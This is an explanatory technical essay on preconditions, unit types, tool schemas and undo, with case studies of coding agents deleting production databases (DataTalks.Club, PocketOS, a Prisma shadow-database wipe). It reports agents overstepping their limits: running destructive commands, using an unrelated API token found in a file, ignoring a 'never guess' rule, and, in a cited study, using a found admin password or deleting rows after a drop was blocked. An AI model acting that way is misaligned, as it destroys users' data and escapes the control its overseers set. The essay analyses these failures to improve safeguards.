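A type checker, a program that examines code without running it, rejects the first call to `record_firing` because the value has the wrong label. It would also reject a bare number. The conversion is now a separate, named step. If the Surveyor code had looked like this, and the vendor's equation had returned `PoundForceSeconds`, the checker would have reported an error when the orbiter team left out the conversion.

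Someone still has to apply the right label. If a programmer wrongly believes that the vendor's equation gives newton-seconds and wraps its result in `NewtonSeconds(...)`, the checker will accept it. Whoever did the hand calculation for the acceptance test might have made this mistake. Unit types help most when one team knows the unit and a later team does not, because the first team can record the unit in a form that is hard to delete by accident. Type checking also doesn't extend to the files a program writes. SM_FORCES wrote its results to a file as plain numbers, so the file would have had to include the unit, and the navigation software would have had to check it when it read the file.

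A weaker kind of check compares only physical dimensions, and it would have missed this error. *A Theory of Conversion Relations for Prefixed Units of Measure* (2022) works through the orbiter's units as an example. Its algorithm reduces each unit to basic ones and keeps track of the numerical factor. If the basic units match, the ratio of the factors is the conversion factor, and if they differ, no conversion exists. For the orbiter this gives:

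```
1 lbf·s = 453.59237 × 9.80665 g·m/s ≈ 4448.2 g·m/s
1 N·s   = 1000 g·m/s
ratio   ≈ 4.448
```

Pound-force seconds and newton-seconds both have dimensions of mass times length divided by time. A check on dimensions alone would stop a program from using a force where it needs an impulse, but it would not catch one of these units used in place of the other. To prevent that error, the checker has to treat the two units as different types or insert the conversion itself. The simple Python labels are also lost in arithmetic, since adding two `NewtonSeconds` values produces a plain `float`. Dedicated unit systems carry units through the arithmetic, so multiplying newtons by seconds gives newton-seconds.

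### Ranges and the order of calls

Many preconditions concern the size of a value rather than its unit. A refinement type is an ordinary type with a condition attached. Calling the backup tool `prune` with *n* = 0, for example, deletes every file on the list. A refinement type for *n* rules this out:

```
prune(files: list of string, n: {v: integer | v ≥ 1})
```

The checker tries to prove that every value the program passes as *n* is at least 1. If the value comes from outside the program, such as from a user, the programmer has to test it first, and the checker accepts the call in the branch where the test succeeded. Ariane's integer conversion could also have had a refinement type, one requiring the input to be within the range of a 16-bit number.

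In principle, a refinement type could express a more elaborate condition, such as the date order that `prune` needs, but only if the list contains each file's date. `list_files` returns only names, which are not enough to tell whether the files are in date order.

Typestate deals with the order of calls by making the permitted operations depend on what has already happened to an object. Suppose an agent's tool for old log files can read from an archive only after opening it. The tool's author can give open and closed archives different types:

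```python
class ClosedArchive:
    def open(self) -> "OpenArchive": ...

class OpenArchive:
    def read(self, name: str) -> str: ...
    def close(self) -> ClosedArchive: ...
```

A `ClosedArchive` has no `read` method, so a script that reads before opening fails the type check. This Python version only approximates typestate, because the old variable still has the type `OpenArchive` after `close`, and the checker would still allow a read from it. In Rust, `close` can take ownership of the archive, and the compiler then rejects any later use of the old variable.

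These checks examine a program before it runs, but an agent that picks each call after seeing the last result never writes a program. The agent's harness can get a similar effect by offering the model `read` only after `open` has succeeded. If the agent instead writes a script that calls several tools, a type checker can examine the whole script before any of it runs, but it can check only what the tools' authors put into the types.

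### What a tool schema checks

MCP tools describe their parameters in JSON Schema, a notation for the structure of data. A schema for `prune` might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "files": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}},
    "n": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1}
  },
  "required": ["files", "n"]
}
```

If the harness or the tool checks each call against this schema, it will reject a missing list, the word "three" in place of the number, and *n* = 0. The `minimum` works like a simple refinement type checked at run time. But standard JSON Schema can't compare one parameter with another, so it can't require *n* to be smaller than the number of files. It also doesn't cover the order of calls or the contents of the folder.

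Tool authors can specify units if they think of it. The schema type `number`, like `float`, doesn't indicate a unit, and one tool in the benchmark from *Beyond Perfect APIs* has a temperature parameter with no unit. An author can put the unit in the parameter's name or add a required `unit` field with a list of allowed values. The field requires the agent to name a unit, though it may name the wrong one.

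Harnesses can go further and force the model's output to fit the schema. The technique is constrained decoding, which Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, set out step by step. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing it at random from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. In constrained decoding, a separate program checks each token. If no continuation could turn the text so far into a valid output, the program sets that token's probability to zero and draws again. For a set L of valid outputs, the text at every step must belong to the prefix language

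```
Lᵖ = {s | there is some s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L}
```

The model can stop only when the text is itself in L, so every output it finishes is valid, but an output cut off by a length limit may not be.

The guarantee covers only the form of the call, and forcing the output into that form can hide a problem. If the user never said how many backups to keep, the model still has to supply *n*, and a made-up 3 looks the same as a requested one. Without the constraint, the model might have left the field out and received an error. Tool authors can reduce this risk by allowing a value that means "not specified", as long as the tool responds to it by asking for a number instead of choosing a default.

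### Type checking while the model writes

Mündler and colleagues extended constrained decoding from syntax to types in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking. In their tests of open-weight models, only 6% of compilation errors were syntax errors, and the other 94% were failed type checks.

An ordinary type checker can't do this because it judges complete programs and would reject almost any unfinished one. The researchers built one that checks whether a partial program can still become well-typed. In one of their examples, CodeLlama 34B is writing a function that tests whether a text contains a whole number. It has converted the text to a number called `num` and has just written `parseInt(num`. Because `parseInt` needs text, closing the call there would be a type error, which the model made when unconstrained. The new checker searches for operations that turn a number into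 text, finds `.toString()`, and allows that continuation while blocking the faulty one. With this constraint, the model chose `.toString()` and completed the function correctly.

The full experiment tested models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of short programming problems. The models had to write programs from descriptions, translate them from another language and repair them. In writing and translation, the constraint cut compilation errors by more than half but raised the number of programs that worked correctly by only 3.5% to 5.5%. A model that solved 60% of the problems without the constraint would reach about 62% or 63% with it. In repair, where every program started with a compilation error, the number of correct results rose by 37% on average.

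The gain in writing and translating is small partly because many programs compiled without help, and the constraint could not improve those much. A program that compiles can also still do the wrong thing. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and a current coding agent can run the compiler and fix its own type errors, so it would probably benefit less. The checker also enforces only the distinctions that the program's types make. If a program stores every impulse as a `number`, constrained decoding will accept the orbiter's faulty equation.

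### Production and test volumes

The same limit applies to the identifiers that agents use. A cloud provider might identify the storage volume that holds a company's customer data as `vol-7c1e` and a copy for testing as `vol-7c1f`. A deletion tool that takes any string will accept either one. A developer could define the types `ProductionVolume` and `TestVolume` and let the tool delete only test volumes. But somebody would have to decide and record each volume's type, and the tool that lists volumes would have to return it. Neither a type checker nor an agent can work out the type from the characters in the identifier. Metres and feet are easier because the conversion between them is the same everywhere, so a programmer can write it once for everyone.

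Such a record can also go out of date. If a team starts serving customers from its test volume at noon, a script that passed the type check in the morning will still pass in the afternoon. Only a check at run time can establish whether a volume is in use, a file still exists or a backup has finished, because these facts change while programs run. The answer may still change between the check and the deletion unless the component does both in one step. For instance, a delete tool could require the version number that the agent last saw and refuse to act if the volume has changed since.

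## DataTalks.Club, February 2026: Terraform run with the wrong state file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering and machine learning through free online courses. On the evening of 26 February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the database and servers behind the course platform with a single `terraform destroy` command. Earlier that evening, the same command would have deleted only some unwanted duplicates, but the agent had since overwritten the file that determines what the command deletes.

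### How Terraform decides what to delete

Terraform creates and changes cloud infrastructure, such as servers, databases and networks. The user describes what should exist in text files called the configuration, and Terraform makes the cloud account match it. To do this, Terraform needs a state file, which records which real object belongs to which part of the configuration. In an example from *Purpose of Terraform State*, by Terraform's developer HashiCorp, the configuration describes a server called `foo`, and the state file records that `foo` is the machine with the ID `i-abcd1234`. Early prototypes relied on tags attached to the objects instead, but HashiCorp gave this up because some kinds of object can't have tags. By default, Terraform keeps the state file in the folder where the user runs it.

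`terraform plan` lists the changes Terraform would make, and `terraform apply` makes them. `apply` creates whatever is in the configuration but missing from the state file, and deletes whatever is in the state file but missing from the configuration. `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state file. Before planning changes, Terraform normally checks the current condition of the objects in the state file with the cloud provider. It does not search the account for other objects, so it treats a running database missing from the file as if it didn't exist yet.

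In Hoare's notation, the two commands that change things look roughly like this:

```
{the state file lists every existing object that the configuration describes}
    terraform apply
{the account matches the configuration, with no duplicates}

{the state file lists only objects that the user wants to delete}
    terraform destroy
{those objects are gone, and nothing else has changed}
```

`plan` changes nothing, but its forecast holds only if the state file is still the same when `apply` runs.

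HashiCorp's reference page for the second command, *terraform destroy command*, describes it as removing all objects that a configuration manages, but does not mention the state file. A HashiCorp tutorial explains more precisely that `destroy` removes everything in the state and nothing outside the current project.

### The evening of 26 February

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev writes that he wanted to move the website of a new project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS, where Terraform already managed the course platform. The agent advised him to keep the two setups separate, but he told it to add the new site to the existing setup because sharing a private network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

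Grigorev was working on a new computer. He assumed that the state file was in S3, Amazon's online file storage, but it was in a folder on his old computer. At about 10 pm the agent ran `plan` and then `apply`. Without a state file, Terraform began creating everything in the configuration from scratch, including a second copy of the course platform. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalled that the plan listed a hundred resources to create, when he had expected five or six. He had switched off Claude Code's requests for permission, so `apply` was already running when he noticed this. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.

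Grigorev asked the agent to use the AWS command line to identify the new resources and to delete only those. According to the interview, he also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. While the agent worked, he packed the Terraform folder on the old computer into an archive, copied it across and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the new resources with the archived ones. The deletions had not finished, although he thought they had. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the production one, and he did not notice.

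The agent then reported that it could not continue as before and would run `terraform destroy`. It argued that removing the resources through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler because Terraform had created them. Grigorev thought this was logical and did not stop it. The command deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform's infrastructure. He found out when the course site stopped loading.

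### One command and two state files

Neither state file was corrupt. Each was right for one of the commands and wrong for the other:

| | State file after the cancelled `apply` | State file from the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Objects listed | The new duplicates | The production infrastructure |
| `terraform apply` | Creates more duplicates | Adds the few resources for the new site |
| `terraform destroy` | Deletes the duplicates | Deletes production |

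With the archived file in place, `destroy` also failed at its intended task of removing the duplicates. The file did not list them, so by HashiCorp's description the command should have left any remaining ones running.

A more specific command would not have been safer. `destroy` has an option, `-target`, that limits it to one resource and whatever depends on it, but the option takes the resource's name from the configuration. Terraform had made the duplicates from the same configuration as the originals, so each duplicate had the same name as a production object. Suppose the cancelled `apply` had created a second gateway server (the name and IDs are invented):

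```
aws_instance.gateway = i-0b2f    duplicate, in the first state file
aws_instance.gateway = i-07aa    production, in the archived state file
```

The command `terraform destroy -target aws_instance.gateway` deletes whichever machine the current state file lists under that name. The agent at first deleted servers through the AWS command line, which requires each machine's ID. That method was slower, but replacing the state file could not change which machine it deleted.

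Many commands take their target from their surroundings in this way. A relative path such as `build/` depends on the current folder, and a database tool may read the database's address from a settings file. An engineer or an agent can read the whole command and still not know what it will affect.

### Why a human check did not help

Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, read the agent's reason for using `destroy` and agreed with it. The reason would have been sound if the state file had been the one he thought it was. He and the agent shared the same false belief about the file, so his agreement was not an independent check.

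Permission requests would probably not have changed the outcome. Users can make Claude Code ask before it acts (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*), but a request to run `terraform destroy` looks the same whichever state file is in the folder, and Grigorev already agreed with the idea of running it.

An hour earlier, Grigorev had caught a mistake because he saw far too long a list of resources. The length of that list depended on what was in the state file, but the agent's argument for `destroy` did not. `terraform plan -destroy` would have produced a similar list, including the production database, without deleting anything. Terraform normally shows such a plan and waits for approval, but Grigorev's timeline refers to an "auto-approve" command. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* warns that the `-auto-approve` option skips approval even for deletions. It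 also describes a safer routine for automated use, in which the user saves a plan to a file, inspects it and then applies that file. The saved plan contains the final list of actions, so replacing the state file afterwards can't add production to it.

The agent had more evidence than Grigorev because it had unpacked the archive itself, and its record showed where the archive came from. In most of Wang and colleagues' failed runs, the evidence was also in the agent's record.

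Grigorev's two accounts differ on the agent's last message. In the blog post, the agent says it will run `destroy`, while in the interview it complains that deleting things one by one is boring and asks whether to run the command. The difference affects how much of the decision was his, but in either version, a list of what the command would delete could have prevented the loss.

Opinions on blame differ too. Grigorev blamed himself for delegating `plan`, `apply` and `destroy` and for trusting backups he had not tested. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (2026) also blamed poor supervision and overly broad permissions. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) lists the case among several failures he attributes to tools rather than agents, though he was writing for Prisma, which was promoting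 its own safer tool. Grigorev is probably too lenient towards the agent. He did reject its advice and switch off its permission requests, but he supplied the archive for comparison, and by his account nobody asked the agent to install it.

### Backups that went with the database

At first Grigorev did not panic, because AWS backed up the database every night at 2 am. The event log showed that night's backup, but he could not open it. When someone deletes a database in RDS, Amazon's managed database service, AWS keeps manual snapshots but deletes automated backups unless the request is set to keep them. Grigorev had never come across this rule, which is in Amazon's description of the deletion call, reproduced in *rds_delete_db_instance function*, a manual page for an R package. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* explains how to keep the backups.

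He saw and agreed to `terraform destroy`, but the rule was documented two levels below that command. Terraform turned the command into requests to AWS, and AWS support later told him that the request was clearly to delete everything.

Grigorev upgraded to a faster support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and support staff replied within 40 minutes. They found a snapshot he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The table of course answers alone contained 1,943,200 rows. The platform held two and a half years of student work, and Grigorev expected that the older courses' data would have been lost for good without the snapshot. AWS in effect had a soft delete, meaning a deletion that can be undone for a time, but customers couldn't see or use it themselves. According to Amazon's description, deleted automated backups can't be recovered, so other customers can't count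 on the same outcome.

### What each remedy does

Grigorev considers moving the state file to S3 his most important change. The move restores the precondition of `apply`, because every computer now uses the same record and a new laptop can't start with an empty one. It would have prevented the duplicates on 26 February, so no cleanup would have been needed.

It does not ensure that the precondition of `destroy` holds. In a project that contains both sites, the correct state file always lists production, so `destroy` always deletes production. The command was briefly harmless that evening only because the correct file was missing. Giving the new site a separate project with its own state file, as the agent had proposed at the start, makes `destroy` safe to use there. By the time of the interview, Grigorev had made this change too. He kept both projects in one AWS account because he thought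 separate accounts were too much work for one person. An agent with access to the whole account can therefore still reach production with other commands.

Grigorev added deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. The Terraform setting, `prevent_destroy`, makes `destroy` stop with an error. It would have worked that evening because he had the platform's configuration in the folder. But according to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, Terraform does not save the setting in the state file, so the protection is lost if someone removes the resource from the configuration. The error message, reproduced in HashiCorp's *Manage resource lifecycle*, also includes instructions to continue by disabling the setting or narrowing the command, which an agent may well follow. The AWS setting is stronger because it also applies to requests that don't come from Terraform. Someone with enough access can still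 turn it off, but that takes a separate, deliberate command. Both settings protect only the resources someone has marked, and neither detects a wrong state file.

Grigorev now limits the possible loss by exporting the database to S3 every night, outside Terraform. Neither `destroy` nor deleting the database affects that copy, though he could still lose up to a day of submissions. He also turned on versioning, which keeps earlier copies of deleted files.

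The daily restore test checks a different precondition, that a backup can be restored to a working database. An hour after the nightly backup, a script creates a new database from it, and another counts the rows in one table. The scripts then stop the new database and delete the previous day's. This test would have shown Grigorev whether his backups worked, but not that deleting the original database would delete them too. The row count also reveals little about missing data unless something compares it with the expected number. The test also adds a precondition of its own, because the nightly deletion is safe only if its target is the previous day's copy and not production.

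Grigorev's last measure was to stop the agent from running Terraform commands or writing files. It would prepare a plan, which he would review before running the commands himself. The ban on writing files would have kept the archive from replacing the state file. Running the commands himself also means that one person knows all the relevant facts. He said in an interview that he would never have unpacked the production state into the working folder by hand and then run `destroy`, which is plausible, because he would have known about both steps. But the check works only if he reads the whole plan each time, and it gives up much of the speed for which he uses an agent. He also said there that he did not want to go back to working without one.

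He did not mention a check for the mistake itself, although Terraform has one. Every state file contains an identifier, its lineage, and according to HashiCorp's *terraform state push command*, the command refuses to replace a state with one of a different lineage unless the user forces it. Unpacking an archive in the folder bypasses that command. A short script could add the missing check by recording the lineage when a cleanup begins and refusing to run `destroy` if it has changed.

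### A similar report from July 2026

Five months later, a developer reported that another agent had emptied a production database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the case to 28 July and identifies the model as Claude Opus 5. The database belonged to a personal project and ran on the hosting service Supabase. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that changes a database's structure through migrations, which are files of ordered commands.

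The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. To find out what structure the migration files produce, Prisma empties a disposable "shadow database" and replays the files there. The agent gave it the address of the production database as the shadow database, so Prisma wiped all 22 production tables and began to rebuild them from outdated migration files. Two tables did not come back because the old files did not describe them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), whose title quotes the agent's message to the developer.

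Unlike `terraform destroy`, Prisma's `diff` command included its target, as the value of `--shadow-database-url`. A reviewer could have spotted the problem only by recognizing the address and knowing that Prisma would empty the database there. The name `diff` suggests a command that only reads. Prisma's *About the shadow database* warns users not to give the main and shadow databases the same address, because doing so might delete all their data. People miss this too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a support request to the hosting company Railway, azarapersi describes making the same error with a live business's database and does not mention an agent. Railway could not recover the data.

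Madden mentions a closer match for the Terraform case, in which an agent dropped 87 tables while trying to add a field. The database address came from `.env`, a settings file that pointed at production.

Prisma had already added a safeguard for agents, described in *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*. The tool requires explicit confirmation when it detects an agent running `prisma migrate reset`. The July deletion went through `migrate diff`, which that announcement does not mention. Prisma 8 removes both the reset command and the shadow database. It also stores a marker in each database with the version of its structure, and a migration will not start unless the marker matches the version it was written for. Madden claims that this stops a migration when `.env` points at the wrong database, but it does so only if the two databases have different versions. If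 a test database has the same structure as production, their markers match, and a migration meant for one will run on the other.

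## PocketOS, April 2026: a delete command with no waiting period

Two months after the Terraform deletion at DataTalks.Club, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. This time nobody had asked for a deletion or agreed to one. The agent deleted the data with a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. If someone had deleted it through Railway's website, Railway would have kept it for another 48 hours. PocketOS and Railway both published accounts, which agree on most of the facts but not on who was to blame.

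### A single request

The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found mismatched credentials. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a Railway service keeps its data.

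To do that it needed an API token, a string that a program presents in place of a password. The agent went looking for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains from the command line. The agent used it to send this command to Railway's API:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups, so the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes, and Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the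 day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the data, apparently all of it, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Crane's post implies the same date, placing the deletion on a Friday, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

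### Four assumptions

PocketOS believed that a token created for managing domains could do nothing else. Crane writes that the company would never have stored the token had it known that the token could do more. The tokens that customers create in Railway's web dashboard differ in how much of an account they reach, but none is limited to particular operations. According to Railway's *Public API*, an account token covers everything its owner can access, a workspace token covers one team's workspace, and a project token covers one environment, such as staging, in one project. PocketOS had an account token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. Crane needed the token-creation form to explain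 what the token could do, but he says it gave no warning.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume's ID. The API's design makes this an easy mistake. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment. The agent's command specified a volume but no environment. Neither company has explained whether this volume had an instance in staging or the agent picked the wrong ID. Either way, the agent could have checked by requesting the details of the volume's instances from Railway before deleting it.

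It is less clear who believed that the deletion could be undone. Neither Crane nor the agent mentions relying on that, but Railway's customers had reason to expect it. Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, had asked for help on Railway's support forum after running the same command, `volumeDelete`. The customer's database would not start because two volumes were attached at the same path, so the customer deleted one, which turned out to hold the production data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour recovery window in the company's guide to volumes applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Deletions made through the API skipped the window, as the API reference indicated with the words "permanently delete".

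The API reference therefore documented that the deletion was final, but the guide that promised a grace period did not. Someone who had read only the guide, or had once restored a volume from the dashboard, would have expected to have two days to recover the data. In *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing* (2026), a Railway employee also told a customer that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period, without distinguishing the API from the dashboard. Cooper's surprise suggests that he also expected some protection.

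PocketOS also expected its backups to outlive the volume, as most people would. Railway's *Backups* includes the sentence "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", but in a list of caveats at the end, straight after a note about out-of-date size figures. Such backups do help when a bad release or a faulty query damages the data and the volume survives, and Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends them for those cases. Crane's argument that they protect against none of the failures that matter is therefore too strong.

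Even the caveat was incomplete. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. But the employee in the data recovery thread had written that Railway does not maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes. The employee may have meant copies that customers can use. Either way, PocketOS could not have counted on Railway's copies, just as Grigorev could not have counted on the snapshot that AWS support found.

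### What the agent could have looked up, and what it had been told

None of these facts was in the command or the token, but the agent could have found most of them quickly. Railway's API has a harmless query, `me`, that returns the user's name and email address and works only with an account token, so one request would have shown how much the token gave access to. The API reference described the deletion as permanent. The agent had no way to learn about the disaster backups, and perhaps no way to learn why Crane had created the token.

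But the agent had reason to stop even without this information. Crane had not asked it to delete anything, and by the agent's own account, its instructions included a rule, in capitals and with an expletive, never to guess. It skipped that instruction when it guessed, so the guess is not an example of an unstated precondition.

The agent also admitted breaking a rule that, as the agent quoted it, prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands", such as a forced push, unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, and `volumeDelete` is not a git command, so the agent violated the rule's purpose but not its wording. Whoever wrote the rule was probably worried about irreversible losses in general and named the tool that came to mind. Crane presents the agent's message as an admission that it broke every rule it had, but this rule does not support that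 claim.

The message is also weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did. When asked to explain an earlier action, a model writes a plausible account based on the conversation, without reliable access to what produced the action. The agent's statement that it did not check the volume is easier to believe, because a log of its calls could confirm it.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) observed similar behaviour in much smaller models. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, they gave agents tasks on nine database systems and stored an administrator's password in one of the tables. Agents with restricted accounts read the password and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had denied them something. Most agents never saw the password, but when they did, Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of 70 trials and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. In the one task designed to tempt them,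 the agents never found the password, but they tried to guess an administrator's login in 127 of 288 trials and always failed. These models are far weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, so the rates may not carry over.

### The dispute over responsibility

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands but relied on instructions that a model can ignore. Railway let a single request delete a production database without confirmation, issued tokens with overly broad permissions, and kept backups on the same disk as the data. Crane adds that Railway was encouraging customers to connect agents to the same API and had promoted its MCP server for that purpose the day before.

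Railway's defence is that its API behaved as it always had. In Abdelwahab's words, "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs", and deployment scripts rely on this contract. The request carried a valid token and a valid ID, and the API reference correctly described the result. In Meyer's terms, the caller met the written precondition and received the stated postcondition, so the routine had no bug.

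That is a fair description of `volumeDelete` on its own, but customers also read the guide, which described a 48-hour waiting period. Railway had already built that waiting period, and at least one employee knew that the API bypassed it, because they had explained this in a thread with a customer who had just lost production data the same way. That thread is harder for Railway to answer than anything in Crane's post, because it shows that Railway knew of the danger before the agent's deletion.

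Others blame PocketOS. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many users on X considered user error at least as important as the failings of Cursor and Railway. In sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one person replied that customers should be fine if they don't leave a production key in a random file. This criticism partly assumes knowledge that Crane didn't have. He thought he was storing a key to his domain settings, and a customer can hardly test a key's permissions by trying to delete things. But Crane was wrong that Railway's tokens could not be limited to an environment or a project, since project tokens already existed. PocketOS had also gone three months without a usable copy of its data outside the volume. A nightly export like the one Grigorev set up would have reduced the loss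 to a day.

Tom's Hardware found no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic. The agent's decision to delete something without being asked is the least excusable part of the incident. But Railway could most easily prevent a repeat, because one change to its API would protect every customer, whatever agent they used and wherever they kept their tokens.

### Why undo helps

Railway made that change within days. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, `volumeDelete` now soft-deletes the volume and keeps it for 48 hours, as the dashboard already did. Railway also delays deleting the backups.

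A check before a deletion can test only for conditions somebody has thought of. To stop the agent at PocketOS, a check would have had to compare the volume's environment with the one the agent was working in, or the token's purpose with the request. Neither check would have helped the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April, who had a suitable token and was working in the right environment. A waiting period covers both cases, as long as someone notices the damage in time. Crane noticed within minutes, so with the soft delete in place, PocketOS would have had an outage lasting until somebody restored the volume.

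To measure how much difference this makes, Kaya and colleagues marked some records as protected and counted the trials in which agents destroyed any that the task didn't require them to destroy. On the database Apache Cassandra, this happened in 62 of 432 trials with default settings. But Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before anyone drops or empties a table, and the snapshots restored the records in all 62. MySQL and SQLite had no usable undo in this set-up, and about 15% of trials on each ended in permanent loss. The researchers ran the recovery seconds after the mistake, which is the best case. In more than half of the permanent losses across the nine systems, the agent destroyed only a backup copy, and the original records survived.

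Undo works only for the operations its designers built it for. ClickHouse, another system in the experiment, lets users restore a dropped table for eight minutes by default, but not deleted rows. It ended with 17 permanent losses out of 68. Railway's soft delete has the same limitation. If an agent connects to the database and deletes every row, the volume itself has not been deleted, so soft delete can't restore the rows.

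The length of the window matters too. A deletion at four on a Friday afternoon becomes final at four on Sunday, before most offices reopen. AWS lets customers choose the period for deleted volumes (*Recycle Bin API Reference*, 2026). Even a long window may be too short for silent failures. The user whose agent ran `prune` on the wrong backups might not look at them for months.

Undo can also have preconditions. When someone deletes a volume, Railway emails workspace administrators a link that cancels the deletion, but reattaching the volume to a service does not cancel it. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes a customer who accidentally deleted a development database, reattached the volume within the waiting period, found that none of the file commands worked, and lost the data. The command-line tool had shown the volume as attached and "Ready",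 with its deletion date on the next line.

It is more dangerous when reattaching seems to work. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, the customer egartei5 had reattached a production volume, and the database and website were back online. The volume was still due for permanent deletion on 12 August, and Railway's support bot replied that the customer had to use the emailed link to prevent it. Someone who did not know about the pending deletion would have seen a working website and then lost the database. An agent repairing its own mistake is likely to use the attach command, since it may not have access to the administrator's email.

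### Confirmation and narrower tokens

Crane's first demand was a confirmation step that an agent can't complete, such as a text message. A commenter on Hacker News, in *Minor point, but one of the complaints is a bit odd*, objected that nobody could then automate deletions, and preferred a cooling-off period, finer permissions and special protection for valuable volumes. Another approach from the same discussion splits the operation into two requests. The first returns a job identifier and a list of the objects that would be affected, without changing anything, and the second carries out the job. An agent could send both requests, so this wouldn't prevent it from deleting data, but the first response could have included the word "production", which the agent at PocketOS never saw.

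Railway promised to make the reach of each token clearer when customers create one. A project token for staging would probably have prevented the loss, since Railway accepts it only for requests to that environment. Customers still cannot use the dashboard to create a token limited to one kind of operation. Akamai, another hosting company, has such tokens. Its *Delete a volume* lists a specific permission for this request, `volumes:read_write`, so a token limited to domains could not delete a disk there. A deletion that does go through is still irreversible. According to Crane, Railway's customers had been asking for narrower tokens for years. When mariocodesforfun asked for a read-only token in *API Token Read Only Access*, the reply was that tokens inherit the user's access. Railway later introduced access groups, which restrict the projects that each team member can see, but according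 to Railway's *Access groups*, they do not change what a workspace token can reach.

Narrow permissions help only if they exclude the operation that does the damage. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, restricted PostgreSQL accounts followed the usual guidance, which lets an account delete rows but not drop or empty tables. Agents destroyed original records in 21 of 432 trials with restricted access, the same as with full access. When asked to free up disk space, some agents tried to drop or empty a table, were blocked, and deleted its rows instead. On Valkey, where most losses came from a command that wipes a whole database, withholding that command reduced losses from 48 to zero.

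For agents, Railway recommends its MCP server, which users authorize by logging in through a browser and choosing which projects to share. No token is stored in a file, and according to a Railway guide for agents, access tokens expire within an hour. This addresses how the PocketOS agent got its access, but an agent that already holds a valid token can still do harm before it expires. In the same guide, Railway tells agents working in a user's terminal to use the command-line tool, which saves its login on the machine. The MCP server's predefined tools limit which calls an agent can make, but the agent can still make a permitted call on the wrong volume, so Abdelwahab's claim that these tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue goes too far.

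### "Deleted" after the fix

The soft delete changed what `volumeDelete` guarantees:

```
before: {the volume exists}
            volumeDelete
        {the volume and its data are gone}

after:  {the volume exists}
            volumeDelete
        {they will be gone in 48 hours, unless someone cancels}
```

The API still returned `true`, and the command-line tool still printed that it had deleted the volume. In August 2026, meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted* reported this as a bug. After moving a database to another region, the customer was left with a volume that belonged to no service and did not appear in the dashboard. Every attempt to delete it reported success, but the volume remained in the list. The same month, alfer-svg's *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) described six different attempts with the same result.

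In both cases, Railway's support bot explained that the deletion had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period. Meirelon accepted this and withdrew the main complaint. The call had only appeared to break its postcondition, which was unstated. The API reference didn't clarify this, because in August it still described the deletion as permanent.

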